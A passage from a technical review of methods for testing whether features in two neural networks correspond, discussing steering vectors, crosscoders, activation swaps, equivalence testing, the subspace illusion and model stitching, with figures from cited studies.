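This requires separate encoders for the two models, each of which works without the other. An ordinary crosscoder doesn't have these, but the four-model dictionary in *SharedSAE* does. If the latent means the same thing in both models, B should behave on $x$ as though the feature had the strength it has in $x'$.

### Comparing mechanisms without a swap

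In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) intervene in each model separately and never exchange activations between models. They test whether two models solve a task with the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. For each model, they make variants by altering components outside its circuit, the set of components that the task depends on. Each variant should therefore use the same algorithm as the original.

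If A and B also share an algorithm, a variant of A should be no more similar to A than B is. Similarity here means how well a linear map can predict each model's hidden states from the other's. Each round makes two comparisons, one starting from A and one from B, and each scores 1 if the model's own variant is closer than the other model. If the total over $n$ rounds is $s$, the result is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

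If the model's own variant is always closer, $s/n$ is 2 and the congruity is 0. If it is closer half the time, $s/n$ and the congruity are both 1.

Sun and Toneva checked this on transformers they had built by hand to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. They then tested language models on completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. The average congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found the families use different circuits for the task.

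Comparing a similarity score with its normal variation among variants is better than using the score alone. But GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their hidden states less alike even if they use the same algorithm. The method also doesn't test whether B's later layers could use A's state. Grant's results with GRUs and transformers show that one model may be unable to use another's state even when their hidden states look similar.

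Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, exchanged activations between runs of the same model. They had five small models solve the same mathematics problems in six languages. For each pair of languages, they took the SAE latents active in both runs, replaced their values in one run with those from the other, and measured how much the next-token prediction changed at the end of the reasoning. They compared an ordinary SAE with one also trained to activate similar latents for the same problem in every language.

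The extra training made the latent activations more similar across languages, as measured by CKA, in nearly every layer. It reduced the disruption per swapped latent in all 25 Qwen layers tested, but in none of the 16 Gemma layers. In Llama, where similarity rose most, disruption fell in only 7 of 17 layers. Both runs use the same model, so a poor map between models can't explain why greater similarity didn't consistently reduce disruption.

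Unlike Grant's swaps, these should change nothing if they succeed, because the problem is the same in both languages. Swapping latents that have no effect would also change nothing, so Bogdanov and Huang ran controls in which they used values from a different problem or shuffled the values among the latents. These control swaps were more disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons, so in most cases the values did matter.

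The figures per latent can be misleading, because the extra training also increased the number of shared latents in Qwen. Total disruption, which is each figure multiplied by the number of latents swapped, fell in 19 of the 25 Qwen layers and rose in the other six.

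## What a failed test shows

Suppose a researcher maps a direction from model A into model B and steers B with it, but B's output shows no sign of the feature. The two features may not match, but it is also possible that the direction doesn't capture A's feature, the map translates it poorly, the layer or dose doesn't suit B, the outcome measure can't detect the effect, or B can't produce the behaviour at all. At least one of these problems must be present, but the failed test doesn't show which.

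### How much a failure should lower confidence in a match

Bayes' rule shows how much the other six assumptions matter. Suppose the researcher starts with a 0.6 probability that the features are equivalent. Equivalent features would pass the test with probability 0.7, and other pairs with probability 0.1. After a failure,

$$P(\text{equivalent} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.18}{0.54} \approx 0.33.$$

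A one-in-three chance is far from a refutation. Now suppose control experiments have shown that the rest of the test works, so that equivalent features would pass with probability 0.95. The same failure then gives

$$P(\text{equivalent} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.05}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.03}{0.39} \approx 0.08.$$

Even 0.7 may be optimistic for a test without controls. If the other six assumptions are independent and each has a 94% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is $0.94^6 \approx 0.69$. For that chance to reach 0.95, each assumption needs about a 99% chance of being true. If B can't show the effect under any circumstances, every pair fails whether or not it matches, so a failure leaves the probability at 0.6.

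### The order of the checks

The first thing to check is whether B's native direction for the concept works. If it produces the effect at the same layer, within the same range of doses and on the same outcome measure, then the layer, dose, outcome measure and B's competence are ruled out as causes of the carried direction's failure. The remaining possible causes are the direction, the map and the match. If the native direction also fails, the researcher has to find out why before concluding much from the carried direction's failure.

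| Order | Possible fault | Control that would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any of the next four | B's native direction produces the effect |
| 2 | B's competence | B shows the behaviour when a prompt asks for it or gives examples |
| 3 | Layer | A sweep over layers includes one where native steering works |
| 4 | Dose | The doses run from no visible effect to the point where the text breaks down |
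| 5 | Outcome measure | The measure registers the behaviour when a prompt induces it |
| 6 | Direction | The direction steers A, and the test in B includes both signs |
| 7 | Map | The same map successfully carries a feature known to work in both models |
| 8 | Match | None: this is the explanation left over |

When each model is tested with its own feature from the matched pair, there is no map between the models to check, but B's feature can't serve as its own positive control. For a steering test, the researcher needs another direction in B for the same concept, such as the difference in B's mean activations between texts with and without it. For an ablation test, the researcher needs a feature that B is known to rely on, and should also ablate the matched feature together with similar ones in case B has a redundant copy.

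### Whether the target model can respond

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows how much native steering can vary between models of similar size. It used function vectors, which are a model's average activations on prompts with worked examples of a task minus its average activations on prompts without them. Adding one should make the model perform the task without examples. Nadaf tried this for 12 tasks in six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and reported the accuracy at the best layer and dose.

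The vector for naming a word's broader category reached an accuracy of 0.902 in the base version of Gemma-2-9B and 0.085 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy for capitalising a word was between 0.41 and 0.87 in the Llama and Gemma models, but below 0.09 in both Mistral models. A category vector carried from Gemma to Llama would probably fail too, and that failure would give little evidence about whether the two models represent the task in the same way.

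Steered models were most accurate on tasks they could already do. Within each model, accuracy with steering correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with accuracy without steering or examples. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect existing abilities rather than teach new ones. This is plausible, but some correlation would be expected anyway, because average accuracy almost never fell below its unsteered level, so tasks that started high also finished high. A correlation between unsteered accuracy and the improvement from steering would be better evidence. The scoring may also exaggerate some gaps, because an answer counted only if it contained the listed word. A model that called a dog a "mammal" when the list had "animal" would get no credit.

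Nadaf excludes a task from later causal experiments in any model where the native vector's accuracy isn't above 0.10. A test of matched features could likewise set a minimum native effect in advance. The minimum should probably be higher than 0.10, because a native accuracy of 0.12 leaves a carried direction almost no room to succeed. B may still be capable when its native vector fails. In the larger Gemma model, the native French vector hardly worked, but the one carried from the smaller model worked.

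Differences as large as the one for word categories may be unusual. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that much the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in two quite different chat models. Billa (2026) reached a similar result in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* by measuring the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the right answer first at each layer. The highest share at any layer in Gemma-2-2B had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the strength of steering in Llama-3.1-8B, across 24 pairs of answer categories.

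Large differences in model size are a bigger problem. In the smallest Pythia model that Billa tested (160 million parameters), steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts, compared with 9 in the largest (6.9 billion). A direction transferred from the large model to the small one will therefore sometimes fail because the small model can't be steered towards that concept.

### Layers where steering does nothing

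Researchers often steer at the middle layer by default. When Billa steered there to change the answer "London" to "Paris", it had no effect in Gemma-2-2B or OLMo-2-1B-Instruct. Steering at layer 22 of Gemma and layer 13 of OLMo did redirect the answers.

Billa distinguishes three situations. If a small trained network can't recover the answer from a layer's activations, the concept is absent and no steering method can work there. If that network can recover the answer but the logit lens can't, the concept is present in a form the model's output step can't decode directly, and steering along a mean difference fails. If the logit lens can recover the answer, steering works. For sequences such as the days of the week, the trained network found the next item in Gemma-2-2B 91% of the time at layer 5, but the logit lens never found it before layer 18.

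Nadaf's results contradict the strict version of this rule. Function vectors worked best around layers 2 to 8, but the logit lens could decode the answers only around layers 28 to 32. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens couldn't reliably find the answer at any layer. In five of those ten, a trained nonlinear probe couldn't find it either, so Billa is wrong to say that no method can work in such cases.

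The two studies may disagree because they steer towards different things. Billa's vectors push the model towards one particular answer, such as "Paris", which has to reach the output step in readable form. A function vector specifies which task to perform, and the later layers still have to compute the answer. If so, the best layer depends on the kind of feature, and sweeping across layers with the native direction is safer than relying on any general rule.

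The steering strength also needs a sweep, followed by a test on new prompts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) chose the strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured its effect on the other half. Choosing the strength separately for the native and carried directions keeps a badly chosen strength from looking like a failed match, and testing on new prompts avoids favouring a direction that did well by chance during the sweep.

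### Aligned directions without an effect

A good match between directions doesn't guarantee that either will steer a model. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. They then steered the models towards mentioning the hint in their written reasoning.

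In Gemma-3-12B, steering raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor by 0.26 on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), 0.10 on BBH (reasoning problems) and 0.06 on GPQA (difficult science questions). In Qwen-3.5-9B, the change was close to zero on MMLU and BBH, even though its vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned. If such vectors came from two models and were aligned by a map, their alignment would look like evidence for a match, but steering Qwen with either would have failed on two of the three datasets.

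On GPQA, all of those Qwen vectors made Qwen mention the professor slightly more often, including the ones built from datasets where steering had no effect. In Gemma-3-12B, too, the size of the effect depended mostly on the test questions and much less on the questions used to build the vector. A researcher who tested a match only on MMLU could therefore reject it, even though a test on GPQA might have given it some support.

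Nguyen and colleagues don't establish why the other Qwen tests failed. They chose each layer by how well a probe could predict whether the model would mention the hint. They call this criterion weak, and in their results probe accuracy was unrelated to the effect of steering. They also used the same three coefficients in all models, covering only a threefold range. A different layer or a much larger coefficient might have worked.

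An average near zero can also hide a large effect. In several of their tests, steering made many answers mention the hint for the first time and made a similar number stop mentioning it, so the changes cancelled out in the average. Counting each kind of change separately would reveal the effect. Composite scores can hide effects too. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of its ratings for concept, instruction-following and fluency, which is zero if any of the three is zero. A direction that makes B write only about the right concept, but in broken sentences, can therefore get the same score as one that does nothing.

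### Poor directions, wrong signs and silent latents

SAE directions are often poor tools for steering. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, and simple mean differences steered better than SAE latents. A pair of matched latents may fail a steering test even when both models can be steered towards the concept, for instance because the latents mainly detect the concept in the input and have little effect on the output. If a mean difference for the same concept works in both models, the failure comes from the latents, and the concept may still do the same thing in both models.

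A programming mistake can also look like a failed match. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions, then tested whether SAE latents matched to those features had the right effects. Matches were scored by the absolute value of the cosine, so a latent pointing in the opposite direction to its feature counted as a perfect match. The first version of the steering code always pushed in the positive direction, even for these latents.

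In one check, the latent's main weight was −0.82. The network's outputs pass through a ReLU, so pushing the wrong way gave roughly $\max(0, -0.82) = 0$. This matched the output with no intervention, so the measured effect was exactly zero. Pushing the right way would have given about 0.82. Bal's tests exposed the mistake immediately, and the code now requires the sign as an input.

Many outcome measures have this floor. If 0% of B's unsteered texts mention geology, steering away from geology leaves the rate at 0%. Steering in both directions would reveal that the feature's direction is reversed. Logits don't have this floor, so a reversed direction would show up in a language model as an effect profile with a negative cosine.

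Bal also found zero effects in a poorly trained SAE for a different reason: for 17 of 22 features, ablating the matched latent did nothing because the latent was never active when the feature was present. The number of such cases depended heavily on the training run. After retraining with a more reproducible procedure, Bal found only 3 among 18 features with a close match. A census of GPT-2 small found one case among seven, too small a sample to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

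Some of these inactive latents could still be used to steer the network. When two features of the toy network pointed in opposite directions, the SAE used one latent for both, but the latent could be active for only one of them. Ablating it had no effect on the other feature, yet pushing it in the negative direction raised that feature 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the others on average. An ablation test would have rejected a match that a steering test with the right sign would have supported. Bal therefore reports every zero effect together with how often the latent was active, which distinguishes a latent that has no effect from one that was already inactive.

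### When steering is unreliable within one model

A feature's effect can't be more consistent between two models than it is within each model. Tan and colleagues measured the consistency of steering within a model, using 40 sets of two-option questions about traits such as self-awareness and willingness to accept correction. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat along mean differences in activations at seven strengths. For each question, they plotted the target answer's logit minus the other answer's against steering strength and fitted a line. A positive slope means that steering had the intended effect.

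The slopes varied widely within every set. In several sets, steering pushed the answers to almost half of the questions the wrong way, and for some behaviours the typical effect was close to zero. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Although the training examples were balanced, steering worked better in some sets when the target answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. "Yes" and "no" answers showed a similar difference. If two models have opposite biases of this kind, their features will seem to have different effects even if the models treat the behaviour itself identically.

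These are older chat models, and Tan and colleagues used only one layer in each, so their figures may not apply to current models. But the problem persists in later work. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors* found both gains and losses on individual questions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to be less reliable when the activation differences for individual examples point in different directions from their average, and when the activations for the two opposite behaviours overlap. Measuring both in each model before any steering would show which concepts are poor candidates for a match test.

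The researcher can also estimate the best score that a match could reach. For each model, this means building two steering vectors from separate halves of the examples and calculating the similarity $r$ between their effect profiles. If the differences between halves are independent noise, the highest similarity to expect between models is

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{r_A\, r_B}.$$

With $r_A = 0.6$ and $r_B = 0.5$, the highest similarity these vectors could be expected to reach is about 0.55. A similarity of 0.45 between the models would look like a clear failure on a scale that runs to 1, but it is 82% of that maximum. The calculation doesn't correct for preferences such as favoring the answer label A or B, because both halves share them. Showing every question with the labels in both orders and averaging the results would help.

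### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken treat failed transfer as evidence that a feature belongs to only one model. They use an exclusivity score to check the latents that their Llama–Qwen crosscoder reserves for one model. The scoring method doesn't depend on the crosscoder.

They train an affine map in each direction between the models' activations and use it to carry a latent's decoder direction:

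$$d' = W d + b.$$

They then steer the first model with $d$ and the second with $d'$, on three open prompts such as "Tell me something", at 11 strengths from 0 to 10. Claude 4.1 Opus compares the two sets of responses and rates the similarity of the changes from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical). Its instructions are to ignore incoherent text and differences in the strength at which a change first appears. The exclusivity score is 6 minus the similarity, so a score of 5 means the effect didn't carry over at all.

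Jiralerspong and Bricken sampled 500 latents from each of three groups (shared, Llama only and Qwen only) in their crosscoder and in an ordinary one. In the ordinary crosscoder, the Llama-only and Qwen-only latents were those with the most one-sided decoder norms. They kept a latent only if it was active, its label let a judge recognise matching texts with at least 80% accuracy, and its effect on the first model scored at least 3 out of 5 for interpretability.

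Scores for the reserved latents were heavily concentrated at 5, while scores for the ordinary crosscoder's latents formed two groups, with many at 1. For shared latents, the two crosscoders had nearly identical score distributions. Several political latents also scored 5, including one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

The inference has reasonable support. The filters remove latents that don't steer even their own model, and testing a range of strengths reduces the risk of missing an effect by choosing the wrong one. Both crosscoders' latents also went through the same procedure, so a generally poor map can't easily explain why the reserved latents scored higher. This makes the comparison between crosscoders fairly convincing. Jiralerspong and Bricken also call a score of 5 strong evidence that a feature is exclusive, but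 that claim is much harder to defend for a single latent.

In one of Jiralerspong and Bricken's examples, a latent for floating islands made Llama describe an island resort with floating houses and a floating restaurant. When the direction was carried over to Qwen, it made Qwen repeat phrases such as "the user is the user", and the latent received the maximum exclusivity score. Qwen can presumably write about islands, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make clear that they mean only that the second model has no direct linear counterpart to the first model's direction. A native control would test this by steering Qwen with a mean difference for islands computed from its own activations. If that steered Qwen towards islands, Qwen would have such a direction and the map would have missed it. The score doesn't include this control.

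The carried directions seem to have had a common problem. In three of the five published examples, Qwen drifted into repetitive text about "the user", although the latents concerned floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. One of the three was the example that the judge rated as nearly identical, where both models kept returning to the word "problem". The offset $b$ is one possible cause, because it should cancel but instead adds the same vector to every carried direction. Alternatively, Qwen might produce such text whenever steering is too strong. Repeating the test with $Wd$ alone and with random directions would help to distinguish these explanations.

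Rarity is another possible cause. The text used to fit the map probably seldom mentions floating islands, so a latent for them could score as exclusive to one model even if both models had the feature.

The evidence is better for the two political latents, because Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested each on 30 relevant prompts. Steering towards American exceptionalism steadily raised Llama's ratings for that attitude but left Qwen at the lowest possible rating. Still, without a native direction for the same attitude in Qwen, it isn't clear that steering at that layer could have raised Qwen's rating.

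The shared latents could provide the number missing from the Bayesian calculation, which is how often equivalent features fail this test. If these latents really are shared, the proportion that fail to carry over is an estimate of that number. If half of them failed, a failed test would lower the probability of equivalence only from 0.6 to 0.45. The reported similarity between the two crosscoders' shared latents doesn't establish this proportion, because both sets could carry over equally badly.

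Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that the score depends on the prompts, the judge, the filters and the quality of the map, and they call it a proxy. They recommend their method mainly for finding candidates for closer study, and say that most of the latents it labels exclusive don't reflect meaningful differences in behaviour. The score seems adequate for that purpose, since a false alarm leads only to some further checking.

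### No effect, a different effect or no answer

A test can fail in three ways. The intervention may have almost no effect in model B, it may have a clear effect that differs from the one in model A, or the data may be too noisy to tell. Only the first two are evidence against a match. If there is almost no effect, B may not use the direction at all. A clear but different effect suggests that B uses the direction for something else.

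An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect is absent. It tests whether the data rule out an effect of zero, and a small or noisy experiment will often fail to do so even if the effect is large. Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher sets a margin $m$ in advance, the smallest effect that would matter, and tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. This takes two one-sided tests, one against effects of $m$ or more and one against effects of $-m$ or less. If each uses a 5% error rate, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$.

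The same idea works for similarity. Suppose a researcher decides in advance that an effect smaller than 10% of the native direction's counts as none, and that a cosine below 0.3 with A's effect profile counts as different. With 90% intervals from resampling the prompts, some possible results are:

| Size of effect, relative to B's native direction | Cosine with A's effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
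| 0.00 to 0.08 | not meaningful | No effect |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | −0.10 to 0.20 | Different effect |
| 0.05 to 0.60 | −0.20 to 0.80 | Inconclusive |

The size in the first column should cover the whole effect profile. If it covered only the outcome the researcher hoped to change, a different effect could be mistaken for no effect.

A test like that of Nguyen and colleagues shows how the numbers work. Suppose steering makes a share $p_+$ of answers start mentioning a hint and a share $p_-$ stop. The net change is $\Delta = p_+ - p_-$, and with $n$ questions its standard error is

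$$\sqrt{\frac{p_+ + p_- - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

If 18 of 150 answers change in each direction, the net change is zero, the standard error is 0.04, and the 90% interval runs from −0.066 to 0.066. This interval extends beyond a margin of 0.05, so the result is inconclusive. If only 5 answers change in each direction, the interval shrinks to about ±0.035, and the researcher can conclude that any net effect is too small to matter. In the first case, even a much larger sample wouldn't justify saying that the intervention did nothing, because it changed almost a quarter of the answers. Intervening along a random direction with the same strength would show whether those changes are more than ordinary disruption.

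The margin has to be chosen before seeing the data, because a researcher who chooses it afterwards can make almost any interval support the conclusion they prefer. It should also depend on the size of the native effect. In Gemma-3-12B, native steering raised the rate of mentioning the professor by 0.26 on MMLU, so a margin of 0.05 would be about a fifth of the native effect. On GPQA, native steering raised the rate by only 0.06, so the same margin would treat most of the native effect as negligible.

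A margin of a fifth of the native effect is 0.052 for MMLU and 0.012 for GPQA. If steering changes about a quarter of the answers, as in the first example, the interval needs at least 240 questions for MMLU and about 4,500 for GPQA to fit inside the margin, even when the observed net change is exactly zero. Nguyen and colleagues had between 129 and 165 questions per test. With that many questions and a native effect as weak as the one on GPQA, a carried direction that seemed to do nothing would almost certainly leave the match undecided.

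## What a passed test shows

Suppose that steering with two matched features changes both models' outputs in the same way. How much this supports the match depends mostly on how often features that aren't equivalent would pass the same test. In the earlier calculation, the researcher started with a 0.6 probability of equivalence, and equivalent features passed with probability 0.7. If other pairs pass 10% of the time, a pass gives

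$$P(\text{equivalent} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.42}{0.46} \approx 0.91.$$

If other pairs pass half the time, the probability rises only to 0.68. Positive controls help much less after a pass than after a failure, since raising the pass rate of equivalent features from 0.7 to 0.95 moves the first figure only from 0.91 to 0.93.

The mismatched pairs used as controls for native steering also provide an estimate of the false-pass rate. This requires a fair number of pairs, since no passes among 30 is still compatible with a rate of almost 10%. The mismatched features also have to be plausible alternatives to the matched ones. For two positive-sentiment features, the alternatives include features for enthusiasm, politeness and advertising, which are much harder to rule out than a latent picked at random.

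### Outcomes that many features can change

Many different directions can make a text more positive. If the test measures only sentiment, a direction for gratitude in model A and one for advertising copy in model B might both pass.

A single score constrains the steering vector very little. For small doses, steering with a vector $v$ changes the score by about $g \cdot v$, where $g$ describes how sensitive the score is to each dimension. Any two vectors with the same component along $g$ therefore have about the same effect on the score. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the vectors that raise the score by a given amount fill a flat surface of 2,303 dimensions. Each further independent outcome removes only one more dimension, which is a good reason to compare whole effect profiles. If that isn't possible, the researcher can add outcomes on which rival interpretations would differ. For example,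 an advertising feature, unlike a gratitude feature, should also promote brand names and invitations to buy.

The choice of summary measure can also make a weak effect look strong. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, tried to make GPT-2 small give the wrong name in sentences about Mary and John. One of their interventions cut the right name's lead in logits by 46.7% on average, but the model switched to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, consider this intervention a failure. They point out that the lead also falls by about 50% if the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the model's behaviour.

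Makelov and colleagues defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same signal, so three components of this strength would together change the answer. This is a reasonable argument for counting partial effects, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only the percentage. A comparison of two models should therefore also report the change in logits and the share of changed answers.

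### Activations the model never produces

A pass is weak evidence of how a model normally works if the intervention creates activations that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose that a model's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They prove that exchanging coordinates will eventually produce a state outside the natural region for nearly any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

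They also tested three common methods: adding a mean difference, substituting an SAE's reconstruction, and swapping subspaces found by a version of distributed alignment search. Each method produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. It matters if the difference switches on a pathway that is silent in normal runs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers A if any of three ReLU units is active. Its two natural A states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and its two natural B states are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes

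$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is zero for all four. The mean difference between A and B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the third unit now has the value 0.5. The network answers A, as the researcher hoped, but only because of a unit that no natural state activates. The second B state also becomes an A, this time through a unit that natural A states do use. The output alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

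One remedy is to move the altered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. An effect that disappears after this correction may still have been genuine, because an average of natural states isn't necessarily a natural state. In the example, the correction turns the third unit off again and the network stops answering A, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify that as an A either.

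A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. When Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context signal to their network, the altered state still gives A while the signal is below 0.75 but switches to C above that. Natural states, by contrast, never give C while the signal is below 1. Passing on one kind of prompt therefore doesn't guarantee passing on another, so a match also needs testing in contexts largely unrelated to the original ones.

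Another remedy is to learn interventions that stay close to natural activations. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the alignment search that pulls each altered state towards the average natural state with the same values of the relevant variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with or without the penalty.

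The benefit of penalizing divergence appeared when Grant and colleagues learned an alignment on some classes and tested it on others. Alignments trained with the penalty were more accurate on the new classes, and the amount of divergence in training accounted for 73% of the variation in that accuracy. So two interventions can look equally successful on familiar classes and differ on unfamiliar ones. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

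For steering, the simplest precaution is to stay within the range of strengths the feature reaches naturally. *SharedSAE* measured the overlap between promoted tokens at a dose of 4. This overlap would be better evidence about normal use if it also appeared at a dose of 1.

### The subspace illusion

Swapping a value from a real run seems safer than choosing a dose, but it can also wake an unused pathway. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and explain it with a tiny network. From an input $x$, it computes three hidden values and an output:

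$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The first value varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call that direction disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only the third varies with the input and also affects the output.

If one run has $x = 1$ and a donor run has $x = 5$, we can replace the first run's component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the disconnected and dormant directions, with the donor's. The two hidden states differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along $v$ is (2, 2, 0). The first run's hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and its output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Replacing $h_3$ with the donor's value would give the same output, but here $h_3$ is still 1. The output changes because the swap uses the donor's value along the disconnected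 direction to change the hidden state along the dormant direction, which affects the output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names, in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. MLP layers have plenty of room for disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output.

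| What was swapped | Reduction in the right name's lead | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the layer's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a much larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which is a clear warning sign. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also eliminated most of its effect. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after a similar check (127.5%).

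Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction can have a disconnected part. They apply the check to $h_3$, a direction in the tiny network that everyone agrees is genuine. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along that part moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, when it should reach 5, so the check would reject $h_3$.

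That result depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the swap gives the full 5 and $h_3$ passes. Rescaling therefore weakens Wu and colleagues' case, although they state in a footnote that it would strengthen it. The check still does badly in this network, because the illusory direction also passes once its remaining part is rescaled. The output is a single number that depends on only one direction, so any swap that keeps only what affects the output replaces everything that affects it.

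The two groups disagree less about GPT-2. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they changed 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP layer, similar to what Makelov and colleagues had found. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the method found an illusion in the MLP layer, while Wu and colleagues conclude that it found almost nothing there. Neither conclusion casts much doubt on the residual stream, where most tests of matched features take place and which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion.

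In tests between models, the two halves of the illusion can be in different models. A map might read information that A carries but doesn't use, and write it along a direction that is dormant in B. B would then respond as predicted, although neither model uses the feature. Ablating the direction in each model's normal runs would expose this, because A doesn't use its direction and B's is always zero, so neither output would change. The same check can fail when both halves are in one model. In the tiny network, projecting out the mixed direction changes the output to 0, just as removing $h_3$ would.

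### Maps that can fit anything

A flexible map between two models can create agreement that wasn't there before. The near-perfect rank-2 stitch between counting networks was a mild example. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested how much agreement such a map can create by stitching image classifiers together with a small linear layer.

In one experiment, the first network had learned to recognise plain background colours, and the second to recognise greyscale digits. The stitched network received images with a colour and no digit. It classified 100% of them correctly at every layer where the stitch was tested, compared with 99.0% for the digit network on its own task. The stitch had learned to present each colour to the digit network as one of the ten digits.

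They then replaced the first network with random vectors grouped into clusters, which also worked at later layers. When they stitched these clusters into a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy was only 4% to 5% at the two earliest layers they tried, but 97% to 100% from the third onward. The network's own accuracy on photographs was 76%. A stitch from an ImageNet network into one that classifies birdsong reached 88% just before the final layer, compared with 78% for the birdsong network alone.

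Smith and colleagues think this works because the representations form well-separated clusters, and accuracy did fall when they added more noise around each cluster. Linear algebra also supports this explanation, because if the averages of ten clusters are linearly independent, a matrix can map them to any ten points. A good fit on ten classes is therefore almost no evidence that the classes correspond. Some stitches failed, but possibly only because training hadn't found a good map.

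For language models, these results apply much more directly to maps that researchers train on B's behaviour than to maps that predict B's activations from A's on the same text. Smith and colleagues trained the stitch on the final labels, so it could pair any colour with any digit. But when a map predicts activations, the text determines which state of B goes with each state of A.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* says the failure occurs because ordinary stitching ignores what each model is invariant to. A digit network should give the same answer when only the background changes, but a colour network shouldn't. Testing the stitch on images that vary one property at a time would reveal this difference. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests using an untrained network as a control here too, to measure how much the stitch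 learns by itself.

A passed test shows even less when the map is nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with no limit on the map, any neural network can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs lead to different hidden states and that the layers can produce every output. Informally, if every input has a distinct hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table from hidden states to the values the algorithm needs.

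Their experiments suggest that this problem also arises in practice. Using nonlinear maps, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights. They also aligned the smallest Pythia models with an algorithm for this task, which those models can't do. Untrained networks reached over 80% interchange accuracy when the task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike.

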